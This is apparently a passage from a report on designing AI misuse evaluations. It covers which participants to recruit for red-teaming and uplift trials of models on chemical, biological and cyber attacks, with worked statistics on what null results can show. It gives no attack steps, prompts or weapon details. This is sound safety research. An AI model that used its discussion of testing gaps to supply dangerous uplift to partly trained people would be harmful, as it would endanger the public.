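The study told participants to act as an advanced persistent threat, a skilled and often state-backed hacking group, according to instructions quoted in a later Ferguson-Walter presentation. A role like this can give people an attacker's goal, but not an attacker's fear of arrest. *Imposing a Cyber Penalty Against Attackers with Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, 2022) reported that decoys slowed and confused experienced red-teamers. A real attacker who suspected a trap might have left at once or taken more time to avoid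 it.

Later researchers can easily overlook such doubts. *A Descriptive Model for Modelling Attacker Decision-Making in Cyber-Deception* (2025) used the Tularosa study, among others, to choose values for traits such as scepticism in a simulation of attackers. Those values still come from professionals playing attackers, however sophisticated the simulation is.

Professional red-teamers are probably reasonable stand-ins for skilled, methodical attackers, but they are much worse ones for someone like the apparently unskilled ransomware seller of 2025. A professional would know how to fill the gaps in a model's answer and might not notice that a beginner couldn't.

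### What a red team's results show about other people

A red-teamer who gets a dangerous answer shows that someone with similar knowledge, skill and access could get one from the same model. Less skilled people could get it too if they had the exact request to copy. But if only a specialist would have known what to ask, the finding doesn't show that a novice could have got the answer without help.

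Finding nothing is much weaker evidence than finding something. Suppose ten specialists each make 30 attempts and all 300 fail. If the attempts were independent, the red team could be 95% confident that similar attempts succeed less than 1% of the time. But one person's attempts tend to be alike. In the extreme case, each specialist either knows an approach that works or doesn't, so the 300 attempts amount to only ten observations. The team could then be 95% confident only that no more than 26% of similar specialists know such an approach, because if 26% did, there would be a 5% chance (0.74¹⁰) of picking ten who didn't.

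Both limits apply only to people like those ten specialists. If the team included no novices, experienced criminals or speakers of other languages, the 300 failures put no limit on how often people in those groups would succeed.

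## Whom should an evaluation recruit, and which cohort should a decision rest on?

People who plan misuse evaluations disagree about whom to recruit. Some want novices, because there are so many of them. Others want experts, because AI may help experts sooner, so testing them would give an earlier warning. Still others want to test very skilled users or the AI alone, to find out the most that anyone could do with a model. Each approach supports a different conclusion, so the choice depends on what a company or government needs to decide.

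### The case for novices

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* found that the forum's member companies all agreed only on the need to measure uplift for low-skilled people, though several also tracked help for experts. It compared the safety policies of these companies, which include Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, as of May 2025.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights had 527 people write plans for imaginary chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. For most types of weapon, participants needed at least one relevant college course but could not have a degree in the field.

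Gupta and colleagues excluded people with no training because they probably couldn't act on a model's instructions. They excluded experts because experts can already pose a threat, and a decision about release should depend on whom the model would newly enable. The argument for excluding experts is good when the weapon is already known, but weaker for new weapons, which an expert might be unable to make without AI. It also doesn't justify excluding people who have a degree but important gaps in their knowledge, since they might become capable only with a model's help.

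They also argue that including experts would inflate the measured uplift by mixing existing ability with help from AI. A randomised trial should avoid this because both arms contain equally able people. Experts are more likely to hide uplift by doing well in the control arm.

Novices are also easier to study. Researchers can find a few hundred people with almost no laboratory experience, whose skills will be fairly similar. A biologist three years past a doctorate and a professor with twenty years in virology are both experts, but they may need quite different help.

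### How many malicious novices and experts are there?

Suppose that one person in a million would try to kill a very large number of people if they could. That makes 300 people among 300 million Americans, and 0.2 among 200,000 Americans with biology PhDs. If a successful attack does the same harm whoever carries it out, an expert must be 1,500 times as likely to succeed as a novice (300 / 0.2) for the two groups to cause the same expected harm.

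Such a large ratio is possible only if novices almost always fail. If novices succeeded even 1% of the time, experts would need a success rate of 1,500%. At the break-even point, if experts always succeed, novices succeed about 0.07% of the time.

For a decision about AI, the number of attacks that AI adds matters more than the total. The same ratio then applies to uplift in percentage points. Experts' success rate can't rise by more than 100 points, so AI can't add more than 0.2 successful attacks among them. An uplift of only 0.07 points among novices would add as many.

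No affordable trial could rule out an uplift that small. Even if every novice in the AI arm failed, researchers would need about 4,500 of them to be 95% confident that novices with AI succeed less than 0.07% of the time. The numbers are a good reason to worry about novices, but they also mean a few hundred failures provide little reassurance.

Historical cases can't fill the gap either. Gupta and colleagues cite figures from the POICN database on 89 biological plots in which someone apparently meant to release an agent. Someone used an agent in 23 of them, and none caused 100 or more casualties. But zero out of 89 is still compatible with a chance of up to about 3% that a plot causes that many casualties, and not all the plotters were novices.

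The calculation also assumes that experts and novices are equally likely to have malicious intent. The figure of one in a million is only a guess, but changing it wouldn't affect the ratio of 1,500 as long as it stayed the same for both groups. Experts may have more to lose, and their employers may vet them. But someone who already wants to carry out an attack might study biology for that purpose. Endo and (if the FBI was right) Ivins show that trained people sometimes have the intent, but two cases are too few to tell how common it is.

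If the expected number of malicious experts is 0.2 and people form such intentions independently, there is about an 18% chance that at least one of the 200,000 is malicious. If intent is ten times as common, the expected number is 2 and the chance is about 86%.

The assumption of equal harm is even more doubtful, because an expert might make something more dangerous than a novice could, or more of it. The table shows how quickly the required ratio falls.

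| Assumption | How many times as likely to succeed an expert must be |
|---|---|
| Equal intent and equal harm | 1,500 |
| Intent is 10 times as common among experts | 150 |
| An expert's attack does 10 times the harm | 150 |
| Both | 15 |
| Intent is 10 times as common and harm is 100 times as great | 1.5 |

The calculation also counts everyone without a biology PhD as a novice, including children and people who have never studied science, whom Gupta and colleagues would have excluded from most of their study. If only one American in ten could act on a model's instructions, there would be 30 malicious novices and the first ratio would fall to 150.

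The "novice" group in this calculation includes graduates, technicians and nurses. Suppose 3 million Americans are partly trained and intent is equally common in every group. The uplifts below are invented, but they show how this middle group could matter most.

| Group | People | With malicious intent | Uplift in points | Successful attacks added by AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 296.8 million | 296.8 | 0.1 | 0.30 |
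| Partly trained | 3 million | 3 | 20 | 0.60 |
| Experts | 200,000 | 0.2 | 30 | 0.06 |

Partly trained people are numerous enough to include a few with malicious intent, and skilled enough that AI can make up for what they lack. A study that recruited only beginners and PhDs would leave out the group responsible for most of the added attacks in this example.

### The case for experts

Suppose a task has three steps and a model can teach only one of them. An expert who already knows the other two can now finish the task, but a novice can't until a later model teaches all three. A trial of the first model with novices would find no uplift, even though that model had already made the expert dangerous.

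A null result from novices can't rule out uplift for experts, because the novices may have failed at steps that experts find easy.

Microsoft's thresholds, as the Frontier Model Forum summarises them, roughly follow this order. For a known weapon, some help to a person with a relevant PhD counted as medium risk. Meaningful help to someone with a general scientific education counted as high, and substantially lowering the barriers for a low-skilled person counted as critical. A company that tests only low-skilled people would learn nothing about the medium and high levels.

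But experts give an early warning only if the task includes something they can't already do well. If an expert knows all three steps in the example, AI can't improve the expert's success rate. A model that can teach novices all three steps could then enable them to succeed without any earlier sign in the experts' results. Researchers who want a warning therefore need to give experts tasks at the edge of their ability, such as work outside their specialism.

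The warning time may also be short. Within months of RAND's cyber trial, Sperisen and colleagues found that AI agents could complete the attacks that almost all of its participants had failed to complete. A company waiting for success to spread gradually from experts to novices could have missed the change.

Evaluations with experts can also raise false alarms, because experts gain something from many ordinary tools. A company that treated every gain as a warning would restrict models that add little danger, so companies need to decide in advance how large a gain would matter, and on which tasks.

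### The case for an upper bound

People may get much better at using a model after its release, and researchers can allow for this by testing participants who are already very good with AI. For *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) interviewed people who had run uplift studies. Most thought that participants in a test of a model's maximum capability should have AI training or experience.

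Testing the AI alone is cheaper still, because researchers can repeat the test for every new model without recruiting anyone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using the results to predict uplift. Researchers would fit a statistical model to past studies, linking changes in benchmark scores to changes in uplift, and run human trials only as spot checks or when the prediction crosses a limit. This is a sensible way to save money, but it needs many past studies with comparable tasks and participants, and there are few. The prediction could also fail when a new kind of system, such as an agent, changes how much the user has to do.

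An upper bound's main drawback is that it may be far above what most people could achieve. In Gupta and colleagues' study, specialists judged that 19% to 69% of the model-assisted plans, depending on the type of weapon, contained instruction at expert level or better. The study confirmed a material improvement over the internet alone only for radiological weapons, one of the four types. Amazon then changed the model and its safeguards, and Gupta and colleagues report that no result exceeded the study's limits in a retest.

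A company that relied on the quality of the instructions would have treated all four types as equally serious. With only the uplift result, it might have been too relaxed about the three types that didn't pass the test for material uplift, because that test was built to avoid false alarms and could easily miss a real improvement. Scores had to rise by at least 10% of the scale and remain statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction, both when participants wrote a plan with AI from the start and when they used it to revise an earlier plan.

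The term "upper bound" can also mislead, because an eleventh skilled user may succeed where ten have failed. Testing the AI alone doesn't give a true maximum either, since a good user can sometimes correct its mistakes and a laboratory task needs someone to do the manual work.

### What each cohort's result can support

McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to say whether an evaluation could "rule in" a dangerous capability, "rule out" one, or both. The same distinction applies to cohorts.

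| Cohort | If AI clearly helps | If no uplift appears |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | Access to the capability has widened to people with little training | Little evidence about anyone with more training |
| Partly trained people | Access has widened to people with known gaps in their training | Some evidence about less trained people, if few succeed with AI |
| Experts | The capability exists, at least in trained hands | Evidence of low risk only if few succeed with AI |
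| Skilled AI users or AI alone | The capability exists, but other people may not be able to use it | The best evidence of low risk, if the test was thorough |

Experts' results can sometimes put an upper limit on how often novices would succeed. If experts could follow any approach open to a novice using the same AI, then novices with AI shouldn't succeed more often than experts with AI. For example, if 3% of experts with AI complete a task, no more than 3% of novices with AI should complete it, so the novices' uplift can't be more than 3 percentage points.

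The experts' uplift alone does not limit how much novices can gain. If AI raises the experts' success rate from 70% to 80%, they gain 10 points. Novices could rise from 5% to 60%, a gain of 55 points, without overtaking them. The limit on the novices' success rate is the experts' rate with AI, which is 80% here, so we learn almost nothing about novices from it.

A low success rate among experts is useful only if they use the AI well. An expert who distrusts a correct answer may do worse than a novice who follows it, and METR's first trial showed that AI can slow experts down. Researchers who want to treat experts' results as an upper limit on what novices could do therefore need to give experts the same AI training, time and encouragement to use it as novices.

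To claim that risk remains low, researchers have to show that any uplift is smaller than a limit they set beforehand. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend an equivalence test for this. They also want studies to have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect of concern, such as a fivefold increase. Hong and colleagues' main result was precise enough to rule out a fivefold increase on those tasks, but not a doubling.

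That conclusion would still apply only to the tasks in the trial. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees pointed out that finding no uplift on one route to an attack doesn't rule out uplift on the others. Researchers have to limit which routes they test to make a study possible, so a claim of low risk needs tests of several routes.

A company should use results from novices to decide whether a model has made an attack accessible to them, and results from experts for a threshold about new weapons. To claim that hardly anyone could misuse the model, it needs an upper bound on what people can do with it. A null result from one cohort shouldn't cancel a positive result from another, because a model can help one group and not the other.

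The Frontier Model Forum similarly recommends combining several kinds of evaluation. It considers expert red-teaming well suited to testing whether a model can produce ideas for biological threats, and uplift studies well suited to testing whether a model can help non-experts who get stuck. But it says the exact combination of evidence needed to decide that a model has crossed a threshold remains unclear.

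### Choosing the participants

Researchers should begin by describing the threat actor's training, money, time and access to other people. This takes almost no effort and makes researchers acknowledge what they are leaving out. Without it, nobody can judge whether a participant is suitable. Gupta and colleagues, for example, gave each participant an attacker profile and a fixed budget, so their results apply most directly to someone with similar limits.

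Starting with the AI alone and a few skilled users is cheaper than testing every kind of actor at once. If they fail even after a serious effort, testing novices is unlikely to add much. If they succeed, researchers can recruit partly trained people and novices to find out whether they can succeed too. This approach also means fewer people work on dangerous material, but the first stage has to be thorough enough that failure is good evidence that less skilled people would fail too.

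Aguirre and colleagues recommend concentrating on bottlenecks, the tasks where a little extra help could quickly lead to more successful attacks. This is especially useful with experts, whose time is expensive. There is little point in paying a virologist for a week of routine steps that every virologist can do.

Researchers should then choose people by what they can do. Gupta and colleagues came close by setting a minimum and a maximum amount of training for each type of weapon, but they relied on courses, degrees and reported experience, which are only rough guides to skill. They invited more than 7,000 people and vetted the more than 2,000 who registered by hand. They ended up with 527 usable participants, about 7.5% of those invited.

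A short, harmless practical test would be better than a rule based on degrees because it would identify self-taught hobbyists and PhDs who have never worked in a laboratory, both of whom the rule would put in the wrong group. In a biology study, applicants might have to measure small volumes accurately or find the mistake in an ordinary protocol. Testing would take time and exclude more applicants, so researchers might have to widen their search.

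Recruiting for convenience can produce a cohort that differs from the threat actor it stands for. McCaslin and colleagues report that some organisations use their own employees or only people with security clearances. AI company staff may be more technically skilled than the threat actor, and people with clearances may know more about the subject. Coworkers may also help each other, which makes it harder to measure what one person can do.

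### Making the cohorts comparable

A sample that reflects the population would include too few people from rare groups to compare cohorts. A random sample of 480 Americans would include, on average, fewer than one person with a biology PhD. Researchers should oversample the rare groups and report each cohort separately. They can weight the results later if they have a reasonable estimate of the mix of threat actors.

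The number of participants needed depends on how small an uplift the evaluation is meant to detect. If 5% of a cohort would succeed without AI, a trial needs about 80 people per arm for a 95% chance of detecting a rise to 25%, and about 720 per arm for the same chance of detecting a rise to 10%. Three cohorts with two arms each would therefore need about 480 people to detect the larger rise and more than 4,300 to detect the smaller one. Few specialisms could supply the roughly 1,440 people that a single cohort would need to detect the smaller rise.

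Experts can instead attempt two similar tasks, one with AI and one without. If scores on the two tasks have a correlation of 0.7, about 15 people tested this way can estimate the uplift as precisely as 100 people split between two arms. The tasks have to be equally difficult, and half the group should start with AI so that practice doesn't favour either condition. Even then, people who start with AI may remember what it taught them and do better on the task without it, which would make the uplift look smaller.

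In one part of Gupta and colleagues' study, a group wrote plans without AI on the first day and revised them with AI on the second. This order matters because no group revised its plans without AI, so any improvement could have come partly from four more hours of work. The comparison between people who had AI from the start and people who never had it avoids this problem.

All cohorts should have the same version of the model, the same amount of time and the same instructions. In OpenAI's 2024 study, experts and students used different models, which makes the gap between the two groups hard to interpret. For security reasons, researchers may not want to give hundreds of novices a model without safeguards. They could instead give every cohort the standard model and let some of the vetted experts also use the unrestricted one, which would show how much the safeguards mattered.

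The model also has to stay the same throughout the study. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees noticed that a commercial model refused more requests after an update, while the team was planning its experiment. If researchers test experts in spring and students in autumn, a change like this could look like a difference between the cohorts. Developers can prevent this by giving researchers access to a fixed version.

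Researchers should measure AI literacy before assigning people to arms. Gupta and colleagues asked about earlier use of language models and tried to give each group a similar mix, an easy precaution that other studies could copy. A short exercise with a harmless problem would be more informative, because frequent users aren't always skilled. McCaslin and colleagues also recommend giving any AI training to both arms. If only the AI arm receives it, the training may teach its members some biology and make the AI look more helpful than it is.

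A small pilot can catch many mistakes before the main trial, including a task that nearly everyone passes or fails. The UK's AI Security Institute includes a pilot study, an appropriate baseline and a chosen type of analysis in the checklist for its experiments. But that checklist is about getting the best performance from AI models and doesn't settle whom to recruit. RAND's interview study gives more direct advice on participants, but RAND's edition of it, *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (2026), is a working paper that may not have been formally peer reviewed.

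### Limiting what participants learn

Every participant in a misuse study may learn something dangerous. If one person in a million has malicious intent, the chance that a group of 527 participants includes at least one is about 0.05%. But a study of weapons might attract such people, and participants can pass on what they learn.

The risk of teaching participants something dangerous differs between cohorts. A specialist may learn little that is new, while a partly trained person could learn exactly what they lacked. Researchers can reduce this risk by using harmless substitutes, such as a safe microbe that requires similar techniques. The substitute may be easier or harder to work with than what it replaces, so using it sacrifices some external validity.

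Publication raises the same problem on a larger scale. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025) proposes three levels of disclosure to balance openness against the risk of spreading dangerous information. The forum's post *Latest from the FMF* describes a laboratory study of novices that it funded with Sentinel Bio, a pandemic-prevention non-profit. Independent biosafety and national security experts were to review the results and decide when to release them.

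McCaslin and colleagues suggest giving sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publishing a statement from that body. Vaccaro and colleagues want government institutes to keep analysis plans in a secure register, so that reviewers can check whether researchers changed their plans after seeing the results. Both proposals need institutes with enough staff to do the checking.

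Secrecy is rarely a good reason to leave out who took part. McCaslin and colleagues recommend reporting how researchers defined terms such as "novice", how they recruited participants, and the participants' age, education, subject experience and experience with AI. A report should also give the number of people in each arm of each cohort, their success rates with and without AI, and the smallest uplift the study could reliably detect. None of these details would help anyone make a weapon. In a very small specialist field, exact ages or employers might identify someone, but broad categories would protect them.
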